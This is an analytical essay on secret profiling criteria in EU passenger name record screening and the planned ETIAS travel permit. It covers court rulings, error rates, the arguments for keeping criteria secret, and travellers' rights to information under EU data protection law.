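# Secret Criteria in EU Traveller Screening: Information, Access Rights and the Right to an Explanation

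## How travellers are flagged at EU borders

National authorities in the European Union automatically check air passengers' booking records before they arrive, to pick out the few whom officers should examine more closely. The EU plans similar checks on visitors who need no visa, through a travel permit called the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). Both systems are designed to compare a traveller's data with lists of particular people and objects, such as fugitives and stolen passports, and with general rules describing the kinds of journey or person that the authorities associate with a risk. The authorities keep those rules secret from the public and from the people flagged under them. How much a person flagged under the rules can find out depends a good deal on where in the process the flag arose and who was handling the data at the time.

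### The booking record and the unit that receives it

When someone books a flight, the airline or its booking system creates a passenger name record (PNR). According to *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (Kuşkonmaz, 2023), a commentary on the leading court case, the record holds the passenger's identity, itinerary, seat, luggage weight, frequent flyer status, payment details and special requests, such as a meal preference or health assistance. Airlines created these records for their own business. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines flying there to hand them over, and European governments came to want the same data. Proposals in 2007 and 2011 stalled, but the 2015 attacks in France revived the second. It became Directive (EU) 2016/681, the PNR Directive, which Member States had to write into national law by May 2018.

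Under the directive, each Member State designates a Passenger Information Unit (PIU), a national office that receives the records, runs the automated comparison and reviews the results. The PIU may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime. Airlines must send the record of every passenger flying between the EU and a non-EU country. Member States may add flights within the EU, and the European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) reports that all but one had done so.

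A Belgian human rights association, Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian version of these rules, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the PNR judgment, the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It found that the scheme seriously interferes with privacy and data protection because it amounts to surveillance that is "continuous, untargeted and systematic". It also limited the screening of flights within the EU. A State may screen all of them only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable; otherwise it must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports. All passengers on flights between the EU and other countries are still screened.

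### One record, from transfer to comparison

Suppose a passenger books a flight from São Paulo to Brussels a few days before travelling, pays an agency in cash, and accepts a detour that makes the trip longer and more expensive. Between 48 and 24 hours before departure, the airline sends her booking record to the Belgian Passenger Information Unit (PIU). The unit's software then makes two comparisons.

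One check compares passengers' data with databases. The directive refers to "relevant databases", which could include the files of an intelligence service or a private company. The Court of Justice limited the term to databases on persons or objects sought or under alert, which police and similar authorities use against terrorism and serious crime. A match means that the passenger, or someone with similar details, is on a list. The European Commission (2020), in the staff working document for its review, notes that a match can be wrong because the passenger has the same name as the person listed.

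The other comparison is with pre-determined criteria, which are rules that the PIU sets in advance and that describe a combination of travel data thought to indicate terrorism or serious crime. They name nobody. The Commission's examples, which came from national authorities, include:

- a booking through an agency that traffickers are known to use;
- a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose;
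- luggage that does not fit the destination and length of stay;
- a ticket for someone else on a suspected trafficker's credit card;
- cash payment or a last-minute booking.

The passenger from São Paulo could fit several of these and be innocent. Criteria appeal to the police because they can flag people they have no file on. In one case in the same document, officers arrested an arriving passenger with four kilograms of heroin. The police had never heard of this person, but the booking data matched criteria that a PIU had written after the arrest of other smugglers.

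People have to write these rules. The Court interpreted "pre-determined" to exclude machine learning that changes the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. With such a system, it might be impossible to work out why the program had flagged someone, and the person who then reviews the result would have little basis for checking it.

A positive result from either comparison is a hit, which no human has reviewed yet. If human review upholds the hit, it becomes a confirmed match, and the PIU may then pass it to the police, customs or another competent authority. The Court uses "hit" for the raw result and "match" for the reviewed one, but a footnote in the Commission's working document reverses the two terms.

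### Human review

The PIU must review every hit individually by non-automated means because, according to the Court, automated comparison uses unverified data and general criteria and so "necessarily presents a fairly substantial margin of error". The Court derived several duties from this.

The State must lay down clear and precise rules to guide the agents who review each hit, and the PIU must have objective review criteria separate from those that produced the hit. Agents use these criteria to check whether the person may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime and whether the automated result is free of discrimination. The PIU must not pass on a result if nothing in the file supports a reasonable suspicion or if the agent has reason to think the result is discriminatory. It must also document the processing, including the human review, so that an inspector or judge can examine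 it later.

The police or customs authority that receives a confirmed match may not, solely because of the automated result, take a decision that seriously affects a person. If that result conflicts with the PIU's review, the Court tells the authority to prefer the review. The authority must also make sure that both the automated check and the review were lawful.

How well this review works in practice is less clear. The Commission reported in 2020 that every Member State had written the duty of review into national law, and that PIUs implemented it through the design of their IT systems and internal procedures. This shows that a person is involved, but gives much less information about how closely they look. The report also predates the Court's stricter standard by two years.

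### At the airport, and afterwards

What happens on arrival depends on national law and on the suspicion. In one of the Commission's case studies, officers arrested a fugitive with a six-year sentence for drug offences as he landed, because the PIU had warned them a day earlier. When criteria flag a passenger, there is normally no warrant, and officers carry out a further check. They may question the passenger or search the luggage, and let the person go if they find nothing. A confirmed match does not by itself bar entry. The Court noted that the screening cannot take away the right of entry that EU citizens and their families have under free-movement law, and that the ordinary rules on border checks still apply to everyone.

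The PIU keeps the record after the flight. The directive sets a retention period of five years and requires the name and contact details to be masked after six months, but the Court ruled that the full five years cannot apply indiscriminately to every passenger. During the retention period, the police may request a record in a specific case, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

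### How often hits prove wrong

The Commission published two years of figures. In 2018 automated processing flagged 0.25% of passengers, and PIUs confirmed 0.04% after review. In 2019 the shares were 0.59% and 0.11%. For every million passengers that gives:

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Confirmed matches | 400 | 1,100 |
| Hits discarded on review | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Share of hits discarded | 84% | 81% |

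Working from the same document, the Court of Justice said that "at least five out of six" hits were wrong in both years. The published percentages support that figure, a little over 83%, for 2018 but fall slightly short of it for 2019. They support a figure of at least four out of five for both years.

In 2019 about one passenger in 170 produced a hit, and about one in 900 came to the attention of the police or another authority. The Commission takes these figures as a sign that the system is well targeted. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, objected in a letter on the review that the few success stories have to be weighed against the mass of data that the authorities process to obtain them. Both points are fair. A passenger chosen at random is very unlikely to be flagged, but on these figures reviewers drop roughly four in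 five of the passengers who are.

The figures combine database hits and criteria hits, so they do not show the error rate of the secret criteria alone, which might be much better or worse than the average. A confirmed match is also only a suspicion. The figures do not cover what happened after the PIU handed over the file, so they do not show how many of the 1,100 had done anything wrong. The Commission warned that the national statistics are not fully standardised and do not lend themselves to "hard quantitative analysis". The figures also date from the first two years of the system, before the PNR judgment required PIUs to revise their criteria regularly to reduce false positives.

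Even a discarded hit intrudes on the passenger's privacy, because someone at the PIU has opened and studied the record. The Commission accepts that this is more intrusive than storage alone, since staff never see most stored records. In 2019, staff reviewed and then discarded hits on about 4,800 of every million passengers.

### ETIAS

ETIAS would move screening to before the journey. According to *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, by the British consumer guide Which?, travellers from the United Kingdom will have to apply online for an authorisation to visit 30 European countries, much as they do for the United States under its Esta scheme. The application goes to a Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026) describes the next steps. Software checks the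 application against several databases, a watchlist of persons of interest and a profiling tool. If there is a hit, a National Unit in one of the Member States reviews the application by hand and grants or refuses the authorisation.

The counterpart of the pre-determined criteria is a profiling tool called the ETIAS screening rules. Article 33 of the ETIAS Regulation defines it as "an algorithm enabling profiling" that compares the application with specific risk indicators. The European Commission first defines the risks, using statistics such as abnormal rates of overstaying or refusal of entry for a particular group of travellers, evidence from Member States, and reports of disease outbreaks. It must review the specific risks at least every six months. The Central Unit at Frontex, which must consult an ETIAS Screening Board, then turns the risks into indicators. Each indicator combines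 some of the following: age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and job group.

An ETIAS indicator describes a group to which the applicant belongs, whereas the Court of Justice describes the PNR criteria that PIUs use as resting on what people do when they prepare and make a flight. A person flagged under PNR criteria can at least in principle look back at a booking and guess what seemed odd about it. ETIAS also has wider purposes, covering illegal immigration and epidemic risk as well as security, while a PIU may look only for terrorism and serious crime. The consequence comes sooner under ETIAS, because a refused permit stops the trip, while a confirmed PNR match usually means officers waiting at the gate.

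None of this has happened to anyone yet, because ETIAS has not launched. In March 2025 the EU planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026, according to the EU Tourism Platform's *European Commission announces revised timeline for EES and ETIAS* (2025). The launch depended on the Entry/Exit System, a biometric database of border crossings by non-EU travellers, which came fully into use in April 2026 and caused long queues and had software faults. In August the EU postponed ETIAS indefinitely, according to Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll out of the ETIAS travel permit* (2026). In mid-October, Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) reported that there was still no date, that a start before 2027 was unlikely, and that anyone selling an ETIAS permit before the launch was running a scam.

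The delay leaves time to finish outstanding legal work. According to Statewatch, Frontex reported in March 2026 that the data protection impact assessment and privacy notices were increasingly at risk of not being ready, and blamed missing Commission guidance that had been due in 2024. Ligue des droits humains has also brought a case on the Belgian law implementing ETIAS. The Court of Justice must now decide whether Belgium's broad concept of a security risk, which includes public order and a State's international relations, respects the rule that authorities may collect data only for specified purposes.

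### Which data protection law applies to which step

Three EU data protection laws can apply to a passenger's data on a single journey. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the general law. The Law Enforcement Directive (LED), Directive (EU) 2016/680, covers police and criminal justice authorities. Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 covers EU institutions and agencies, including Frontex.

The Court of Justice applies the LED rather than the GDPR only if two conditions are met. The purpose must be to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute crime, or to carry out criminal penalties, and the body doing the work must be a competent authority, meaning one with public powers for that purpose. Airlines must send passenger data for police purposes, but they hold no public powers, so the GDPR covers their collection and transfer of the data. The GDPR also covers border guards' checks on whether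 a visitor may enter, because those checks do not have a criminal law purpose.

| Step | Who handles the data | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Booking, and transfer to the PIU | Airline | GDPR |
| Comparison, hit and human review | PIU | LED |
| Examination on suspicion of terrorism or serious crime | Police, customs | LED |
| Check on the conditions of entry | Border authority | GDPR |
| ETIAS screening at the centre | Frontex | Regulation 2018/1725 |
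| Decision on an ETIAS permit | National Unit | GDPR |
| Purely national-security activity | Intelligence service | None of the three; national law |

Airlines also send authorities passengers' passport details under an older directive on advance passenger information, which is meant for border control. The Court held that the GDPR applies when a public authority handles data under both directives. Within an ETIAS National Unit, however, police assess applications for links to terrorism or serious crime under the LED, even though the GDPR governs the decision on the permit.

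The last row of the table should stay empty for PNR data. The Belgian law had listed monitoring by the intelligence services among its purposes, but the Court ruled that out and added that authorities may not keep PNR data in a database that also serves that purpose. In practice, however, PNR processing and intelligence work can be hard to separate. The Commission observed that some countries place their PIU in an interior ministry, others in a border guard and some in a state security agency.

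This division determines whom travellers must ask for information and how much can be withheld from them. The airline can provide its copy of the booking under the GDPR, but only the PIU holds the hit. The PIU works under the LED, which gives it more room to refuse, and because the LED is a directive, travellers have to rely on each country's law implementing it. In 2020 the Commission found that the PNR laws of three Member States did not refer correctly to that implementing law. A complaint about Frontex would go to the European Data Protection Supervisor, and one about a National Unit would go to a national authority. A traveller stopped at an airport cannot tell from the stop alone whether the cause was a criterion, a namesake on a watchlist, a doubt about the passport or chance, and so does not know which of these laws to invoke.

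## What is kept secret, and why

A pre-determined criterion is the hardest cause of a stop for a traveller to discover, because it is a general rule inside the PIU's software and the PIU does not publish it. If her passport is in doubt, she has the passport with her, and if she is confused with a wanted namesake, an officer can clear up the mistake because it concerns one person.

### Rules, lists and scores

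A pre-determined criterion is a rule about how passengers book or travel. The PIU sets it before comparing any passenger's record with it, and applies it to every record from the flights that the State screens.

A database of wanted persons starts from an identity that the police already have, such as a name or a passport number. The Court of Justice also requires entries in these databases to rest on objective and non-discriminatory factors, and it allows PIUs to use the databases only against terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel.

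A watchlist also lists particular people, but they need not be wanted for anything. ETIAS will have a watchlist, separate from its screening rules. Statewatch describes it as Europol's list of potential terrorists and criminals.

A machine-learning program examines the records of earlier passengers, including some whom the police caught, identifies the features that distinguish the offenders, and uses them to score each new passenger. Nobody has to write down the scoring rule, and some programs keep adjusting it as new results come in.

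Criteria are also kept secret for a different reason than wanted lists. Telling a man that he is on a wanted list warns him, but telling him which criterion he met reveals something about how every later passenger is screened, and he can pass that on. The police may therefore want to withhold a criterion even from someone they know to be innocent.

### What makes a criterion lawful

Article 6(4) of the directive sets the conditions, and the Court explained them in the PNR judgment.

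Criteria may "in no circumstances" be based on a person's race or ethnicity, religious, philosophical or political convictions, trade union membership, health, or sex life or orientation. The Court took this to cover indirect discrimination, so a neutrally worded rule is unlawful if it puts people with one of those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. A hypothetical rule that selected people who requested halal or kosher meals would be unlawful even though it did not mention religion. Nationality, sex and age are not on the list, but a criterion that used nationality might still be unlawful in its effects, depending on whom it selected.

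Criteria must also be targeted, proportionate and specific. The Court takes this to mean that the PIU must write them to pick out people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime. The German government pointed out at the hearing that authorities can look at how people behave when they prepare and make a flight. The Court agreed, provided that the authorities' findings and experience suggest that people who behave that way may be involved in such offences.

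The Court also held, based on an answer from the Commission, that criteria must take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. The judgment gives no example, but presumably a last-minute booking should count for less when the passenger makes the same business trip every month.

The PIU must review its criteria regularly, in cooperation with the police and other competent authorities, though the judgment sets no interval for these reviews. It must update the criteria when the circumstances that justified them change, and use past results to reduce false positives. National law must lay down clear and precise rules for choosing criteria, and a PIU may not add methods of advance screening that the directive does not mention.

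Some critics doubt that any criterion can be well targeted. Thönnes (2022), who had worked for a German organisation on a similar case against the directive, argued in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* that a very high rate of false positives is close to a mathematical certainty, because the people sought are so rare among passengers. Suppose, for example, that 100 of a million passengers are smuggling drugs, and that a rule catches 80 of them while flagging only 0.2% of everyone else. The rule flags about 2,080 people, and only one in 26 of them is a smuggler. Even so, a passenger it flags is more than 380 times as likely as the average passenger to be smuggling. That seems a fair reason to open her file, but not to do much more before someone has read it.

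### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

The Court's first reason for excluding systems that change their own criteria or weights rests on the word "pre-determined". Its second reason, which does not depend on the wording, concerns the traveller's ability to contest the result.

Article 47 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU guarantees an effective remedy in court. A traveller who believes that a criterion singled her out because of her ethnic origin can ask a judge to decide whether it did, and the judge needs to know what produced the hit. If the PIU used a written rule, somebody can still read it, even if the PIU keeps it from her. If a program has rewritten its own criteria, there may be nothing intelligible to read, even for a judge with full access. The officer who reviews the hit and the inspectors who monitor the PIU would have the same problem. The Court could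 therefore accept a good deal of secrecy about rules that officials understand while rejecting a system that nobody understands.

The scope of the ban is less certain. Thönnes reads it as covering systems that can change their criteria without any human intervention or review, and systems too opaque for an effective remedy. Commentators praised it as a prohibition on self-learning algorithms, which he says is not strictly true. On his reading, a PIU could still use learning methods in which people intervene, or a future program that gives satisfactory reasons for its results. He warns that security agencies could get round the ban by choosing the right kind of system. One possibility is a program that searches old records for patterns and proposes a rule, which an official then approves and freezes. The rule would be readable and fixed in advance, so the ban would not obviously cover it,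 even if the official could not say why the pattern holds. Whether a fixed rule counts as artificial intelligence under the EU's AI Act is a separate question.

This matters for ETIAS because eu-LISA, the agency that maintains the EU's border databases, has announced that the system may use AI. Statewatch reads the agency's report as allowing AI tools alone to process a decision that marks someone as a risk, and quotes the academic Niovi Vavoula as saying that "all options are open". The PNR judgment concerns a different law. Article 33 of the ETIAS Regulation does not use the word "pre-determined", but it gives the Central Unit at Frontex the task of defining, assessing, revising and deleting the indicators. Software that revised them on its own would be hard to reconcile with that article, and the Court's reasoning about the right to a remedy would apply equally to a refused visitor and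 a flagged passenger.

### An invented rule and its layers

"The criteria are secret" can mean several things, which the invented rule below helps to separate. The rule uses kinds of behaviour that the Commission has described publicly, but its conditions, points and limits do not come from any PIU.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Ticket bought less than seven days before departure | +2 |
| Payment in cash through a travel agency | +2 |
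| Connection that adds six hours or more to the shortest route on sale | +2 |
| Stay of under five days with two or more checked suitcases | +2 |
| At least three earlier trips on the same route for the same employer | −3 |

A total of 6 or more on a flight from South America produces a hit. The passenger from São Paulo, who booked a few days ahead, paid an agency in cash and accepted a long detour, scores 6. If she had paid by card, she would have scored 4 and nobody would have looked at her record. If she made the trip regularly for work, she would score 3.

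An authority could hide any of six things about this rule:

| Layer | In the example | PNR | ETIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| That screening exists | Passengers' records go through software | Public | Public |
| Which data it uses | Booking date, payment, route, luggage | Categories public | Categories public |
| The type of behaviour or person sought | Hurried, costly, hard-to-trace travel | Examples public | Method public, groups not |
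| The exact rule | Seven days, six hours, five conditions | Secret | Unpublished |
| Weights and threshold | The points, and the total of 6 | Secret | Unpublished |
| The fact of a hit | This passenger scored 6 | A stop may hint at it | A delay may hint at it |

The weights should be treated as a separate layer of secret information. A traveller who knows only the five conditions would have to avoid all the suspicious ones to be safe. If he also knows the points and the threshold, he can work out that meeting two will not get him flagged, and choose the two that suit him best.

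During the administrative procedure, the authorities may also withhold the separate criteria that PIU staff use to review each hit. The Court allows this on the same terms as for the pre-determined criteria, so long as the person affected can understand how the review criteria work.

### The argument from evasion

The case for secrecy is that if the authorities disclosed a rule, offenders could learn it and would then change their behaviour, so the screening would stop working, and that no lesser degree of secrecy would prevent this.

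Evidence that offenders look for such information is thin. The Council of the EU's *Improving compliance with the judgment in case C-817/19* (2022), a discussion paper that the Council's Presidency wrote for national governments, reports that a number of delegations said terrorists and criminals "will seek out any information about selection procedures and results" to get round the PIUs' targeting, but it cites no case in which they did. The remark concerned the selection of flights within the EU, although the same worry applies to criteria. One option in the paper was for airlines to go on sending every record and for PIUs to delete at once those from flights they had not selected, so that the airlines would not learn which flights had been selected. That option would transfer more people's data for the sake of secrecy.

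A gang could clearly learn from disclosure, though, and could learn something even without it. It might send two couriers with empty suitcases on the same flight, one with a ticket bought in cash and the other by card, and note whom the officers stopped. The results would be unreliable, since reviewers discard most hits and officers stop people for other reasons. But written confirmation of a hit would remove much of that uncertainty. This is a better reason for caution about confirming hits than any the Council paper gives.

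Organised groups would probably adapt if the criteria were disclosed. VisasNews' *Fake documents, visa misuse and tighter checks* reports that Frontex's latest annual risk analysis describes criminal networks at Europe's borders as adapting more quickly, though this refers to border crime in general and not to people evading criteria. Much of the behaviour in the invented rule is easy to change. A courier can buy a ticket earlier and take a direct flight. Other changes have drawbacks for the offender, since paying by card leaves a trail and booking weeks ahead commits a gang to a date and a name. A person acting alone on short notice may be unable to make such changes. Disclosure would therefore help some offenders a great deal and others very little, and the best organised would tend to benefit most.

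Even if offenders adapted to criteria they knew, screening would not necessarily fail. Comparison with databases would still work, since changing how they pay for a ticket does not stop someone from being wanted. PIUs must also revise their criteria, so a leaked rule would lose its value to offenders once the PIU replaced it. In the heroin case in the European Commission's 2020 staff working document, the PIU wrote its criteria after the arrest of other smugglers, so it can learn from offenders' methods as they change. Nobody outside the authorities can say how much less effective screening would be, because the published figures do not separate criteria hits from database hits.

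Disclosure could still do real damage, some of it to innocent people. In the earlier example, 80 of 2,080 hits were smugglers. If half of those smugglers learned the rule and avoided it, the PIU would have 40 smugglers among 2,040 hits, and the share of correct hits would fall from about 4% to 2%. Ordinary passengers who book late and pay cash would still produce as many hits as before. A defender of secrecy can fairly say that disclosure would make the rule less proportionate as well as less useful.

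The claim that less secrecy would not be enough is the weakest part of the argument. The governments seem not to have believed it in 2022, since the Council paper asked delegations what mechanisms could inform people without harming the future use of the criteria. A PIU could describe the types of behaviour it looks for but keep the limits and weights secret, as the Commission's published examples already do in part. It could also disclose rules it no longer uses, or show the rules in use to a judge or a supervisory authority without helping smugglers evade them.

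Whether to tell a flagged passenger which features of her own booking counted is a harder question. Under the invented rule, she would learn that timing, payment and route mattered, but nothing about the suitcases, the points or the allowance for regular business travel. One answer reveals little, but a gang that collected answers from twenty couriers could reconstruct most of the rule. An authority therefore has some reason to refuse even requests that look harmless. How strong that reason is depends on how many people ask and how long the rule stays in use.

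The argument strongly supports withholding the exact rule, weights and threshold while the PIU is using them. It supports some caution about confirming a hit, at least while an investigation is open or where couriers might be testing the system. It hardly supports hiding the existence of screening, the data involved or the general type of behaviour, all of which the EU has already made public to some degree. Secrecy about the rule also keeps passengers from detecting indirect discrimination, because that requires comparing the rule with the people it catches, and a passenger has access to neither.

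### ETIAS: an open method and unpublished indicators

The EU has published more about how ETIAS will choose its risk groups than about how PIUs choose their criteria. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), the ETIAS Regulation, lists every field that an indicator may use, from age range to job group. Under the European Commission's *Delegated Decision on further defining security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risks* (2021), the Central Unit looks for groups of travellers whose rates of overstaying or refusal are abnormal compared with other groups, then identifies the characteristics their members share. Member States add their own analyses. For a security risk, an analysis must describe past incidents, list the known facts and evidence, and give the characteristics of the travellers concerned. The State must review it at least every six months.

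The decision names no group and gives no figure for "abnormal". The Regulation requires the Commission to specify the risks in a further act, but no published act contains the indicators that Frontex will base on them. Amanda Musco Eklund, in *Frontex and 'Algorithmic Discretion' (Part I)* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), reports that she and other researchers asked Frontex and eu-LISA for documents on how the algorithm would work and were refused on grounds of public security and the need to protect an ongoing decision-making process. Under EU rules on access to documents, a competing public interest cannot outweigh the public security ground.

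Her larger objection is to how much power this leaves Frontex. The Regulation requires indicators to be targeted, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and to combine certain kinds of data, but it does not say how to weigh one trait against another. She calls the result "algorithmic discretion", meaning that an algorithm contains choices the legislature should have made, or at least limited, in published law. She describes the gap accurately, but the name fits less well while Frontex officials write fixed indicators, because the discretion is then theirs. It would fit better if AI tools began to set the weights.

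An ETIAS hit leads to manual review, and a National Unit takes the final decision. But the statistics meant to constrain Frontex's choice of risk indicators could partly reflect its earlier choices. Software will grant a permit automatically when there is no hit, so refusals will come from applicants who produced one. If an indicator picks out a group, more of its members will face review and some will be refused. The group's refusal rate will then rise, and the Regulation lists abnormal refusal rates among the grounds for defining a risk. PIUs have, if anything, more freedom than Frontex, since no public act specifies the risks behind PNR criteria.

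The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees EU bodies, found similar weaknesses in a parallel scheme for people who do need a visa. *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Decision on specifying the risks* (2022) concerns a Commission draft under which the Central Unit would write the list of risks itself. The unit and the Member States could depart from the general rules for calculating abnormal rates when a risk made this necessary. The unit would also have to reassess every risk every six months, but the draft set no rules for this and did not explain how the unit would keep the risks from leading to discrimination. The EDPS asked for rules on reassessment, and for two advisory boards to give an opinion on every departure from the general rules.

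ETIAS has a comparable body, the Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, which can only advise. Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board* lists its members as Frontex's fundamental rights officer and representatives of the EDPS, the European Data Protection Board, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) and Frontex's consultative forum. FRA reports that in April 2026 the board discussed evaluations of the screening rules before and after their use.

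According to Statewatch, the board's first guidance note, *The risk for discrimination in the context of the ETIAS screening rules*, gives nationality and country and city of residence as examples of prohibited indicators because they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. The board's example was Detroit, where it put the Black share of the population at 80%. An indicator that used residence there could expose Black applicants to bias without any record of their race. Yet Article 33 of the Regulation expressly allows indicators to include these fields. It forbids indicators based on information revealing race, colour or ethnic origin, so whether a particular indicator is lawful may depend on its exact combination of fields, which Frontex does not publish.

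Preventing evasion is a weaker reason for that secrecy than it is for keeping PNR criteria secret. An applicant cannot change her age or nationality to escape an indicator, and few people would move house for a travel permit. But applicants state their own education and occupation on the form, so someone who knew which answers caused trouble could give different ones. A smuggling network could also recruit people who fit no indicator. The argument barely applies to epidemic risk, since the Central Unit will work partly from outbreaks that the World Health Organization has already announced.

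## What travellers are told without asking

Data protection law requires the bodies that handle a traveller's data to give her certain information even if she does not ask. This duty applies to the airline and the PIU and, once ETIAS starts, to Frontex and the National Units. It does not cover the exact criteria, but it might cover the less sensitive facts that software compares bookings with general rules and that it picked out this particular traveller.

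### Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive

The PIU's duty comes from Article 13 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), the LED. Article 13(1) requires the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data, to make five things available to everyone. A recital of the directive allows this to be done on a website, so a PIU can comply without contacting anyone. Article 13(2) requires the controller to give a person further information "in specific cases", so that she can exercise her rights. To do this, the PIU has to reach her, although Article 12 asks only for "reasonable steps".

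The table compares both lists with what Ireland's PIU publishes on Immigration Service Delivery's *Passenger Name Record Data* page, which reflects a new Irish PNR law of 9 November 2026.

| Information required | Article | On the Irish page |
|---|---|---|
| Who the controller is | 13(1) | The PIU, part of the justice department |
| Data protection officer's contact details | 13(1) | An email address |
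| Purposes | 13(1) | Fighting terrorism and serious crime |
| Right to complain | 13(1) | To the Data Protection Commission |
| Right to request access, correction, erasure or restriction | 13(1) | Explained, with a form for access |
| Legal basis | 13(2) | Part 19 of the new law |
| How long the unit keeps the data | 13(2) | Six months, or longer if linked to serious crime or terrorism |
| Categories of recipients | 13(2) | Named Irish authorities, other PIUs, Europol, sometimes non-EU countries |
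| Further information "where necessary" | 13(2) | Nothing on automated comparison |

Article 13(3) allows Member States to delay, restrict or omit the Article 13(2) information, on grounds such as protecting an investigation. They have no such power over the Article 13(1) information, so a PIU may never hide the purposes of its processing or the right to complain. A State must legislate for any restriction, which must be necessary and proportionate and may last only as long as it remains so. An officer therefore cannot invent a restriction at the airport, and one that was justified during a search may lapse when the investigation ends.

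Article 13(4) lets a State define whole categories of processing that fall under one of the grounds. A State could try to place all PNR screening in such a category. The category would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but nobody would have to weigh individual passengers' cases.

Neither list mentions profiling or automated decisions. The closest item is the further information that the directive requires "where necessary", especially when data are collected without the person's knowledge. A booking record fits that description only partly, since the passenger knows she gave her details to the airline. But the PIU creates the hit itself, and she has no way of knowing about it.

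### The airline's notice

Article 13 of the GDPR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), requires the airline to tell passengers, when it collects their data, the recipients or categories of recipients. An airline should therefore disclose that it passes bookings to public authorities. The GDPR also requires notice of certain automated decisions, but the airline does not apply the screening criteria or know whom they flag.

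The PNR Directive adds little. It deals with informing passengers in a recital, which explains the law but is not binding by itself. The Dutch government's memorandum on the national PNR law summarises the requirement as giving passengers clear and accurate information about the collection of PNR data, its purpose and their rights. This summary does not mention methods of comparison either.

Regulators had worked on such notices long before PIUs existed. After the EU's 2007 agreement on sending PNR data to the United States, the Article 29 Working Party, the forerunner of the European Data Protection Board, advised airlines and travel agents to inform passengers when they buy a ticket and again when the seller confirms the flight. It explained how to do this by telephone, in person and online, and drafted model notices. The advice did not concern PIUs, but it addressed a problem that the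 passenger from São Paulo would share, since she paid a travel agency in cash and might never have seen a notice on the airline's website.

### What the authorities publish about criteria

The Irish page lists all 19 categories of booking data and explains that the PIU selects flights within the EU by assessing risk. It mentions sharing "the results of processing", but a reader would not learn that software compares bookings with rules, or that it could flag someone with no police record. The page probably satisfies Article 13, which does not require either fact to be disclosed.

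Dutch authorities have published more, but not where a passenger would look first. In Pi-NL's *Jaarrapportage Functionaris Gegevensbescherming Passagiersinformatie-eenheid Nederland 2025* (2026), the data protection officer of the Dutch PIU writes that the unit compares passenger data with carefully tested sets of risk criteria, such as particular travel behaviour and routes. The officer addresses the report to the minister, parliament and the supervisory authority. A passenger who wants her own data is more likely to find the Government of the Netherlands' *Can I view, change or erase flight information?*, which explains how to write to customs, the PIU or the airline. That page does not mention risk criteria and refers readers to other pages for how organisations use the data. The PIU received 35 access requests in 2025, while the country's main airport handles tens of millions of passengers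 a year.

Two countries are too few to represent all PIUs, but they show that a PIU can describe its criteria in general terms. Leaving such a description out of a passenger notice does not keep anything secret, because the European Commission's public web page *Passenger name record (PNR)* already states that PIUs process the data against pre-determined criteria. But passengers who do not suspect that such criteria exist would find such a page only by chance.

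### What ETIAS applicants will be told

ETIAS applicants fill in a form themselves, so the authorities could inform each of them when they apply. Under Article 64 of the ETIAS Regulation, when the system collects applicants' data, they must receive information on how to exercise their data protection rights. They must also receive contact details for Frontex's data protection officer and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Article 71 requires the Central Unit to publish 18 further items on a public website, including the deadlines for decisions, the right to appeal and how long the system stores data.

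*Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Karaiskou and Vavoula, 2026) found that these items mention neither automated decision-making nor profiling. The closest one is a statement that the authorities use the data for border management, including "checks in databases". An applicant who read that would expect a search for her name or passport number, not software that compares her age range, city, education and job group with risk indicators. The paper argues that the description could mislead applicants about what may lead to a refusal, and that someone refused after matching a screening rule might never learn that profiling was involved.

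They are right about the list, but Frontex could fix the problem without a change in the law. Article 71 requires "all relevant information" and then sets out what this must include, so the 18 items are a minimum and the Central Unit could add a sentence about the screening rules. The legislation already describes those rules, and according to a recital of the Regulation, applicants should receive an email with links to the legislation. But this is weak notice, because the reader would have to find the relevant article among more than ninety.

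Article 64 also preserves Frontex's general duty to inform under the data protection law for EU bodies. Like the GDPR, that law requires notice of automated decisions, but mainly those made without human involvement. Frontex could argue that this requirement does not apply because an official decides every refusal.

Even a well-written notice may not register with travellers. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite a survey by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights of about 570 visa applicants, in which only 11% said that the application form had informed them how the authorities would process their data. Some of the others may have overlooked or forgotten the text, but they too were left without information they could use later.

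### The AI Act sends the police back to Article 13

Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring authorities to say plainly that they used software. It covers high-risk AI systems, including those that assess the security, migration or health risk of people entering a Member State. An authority that uses such a system to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them, must tell those people that it is doing so. Human review does not remove this duty, whereas it can remove the similar duty under the GDPR.

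For law enforcement, the same paragraph provides only that Article 13 LED applies. This probably just replaces the AI Act's general duty with the more flexible police rule, which would leave a PIU's passengers with the same rights to information as before the Act. One could argue that the sentence must add something, because Article 13 already bound the police. On that reading, the use of AI becomes part of the "further information" that a person should receive, unless a lawful restriction applies.

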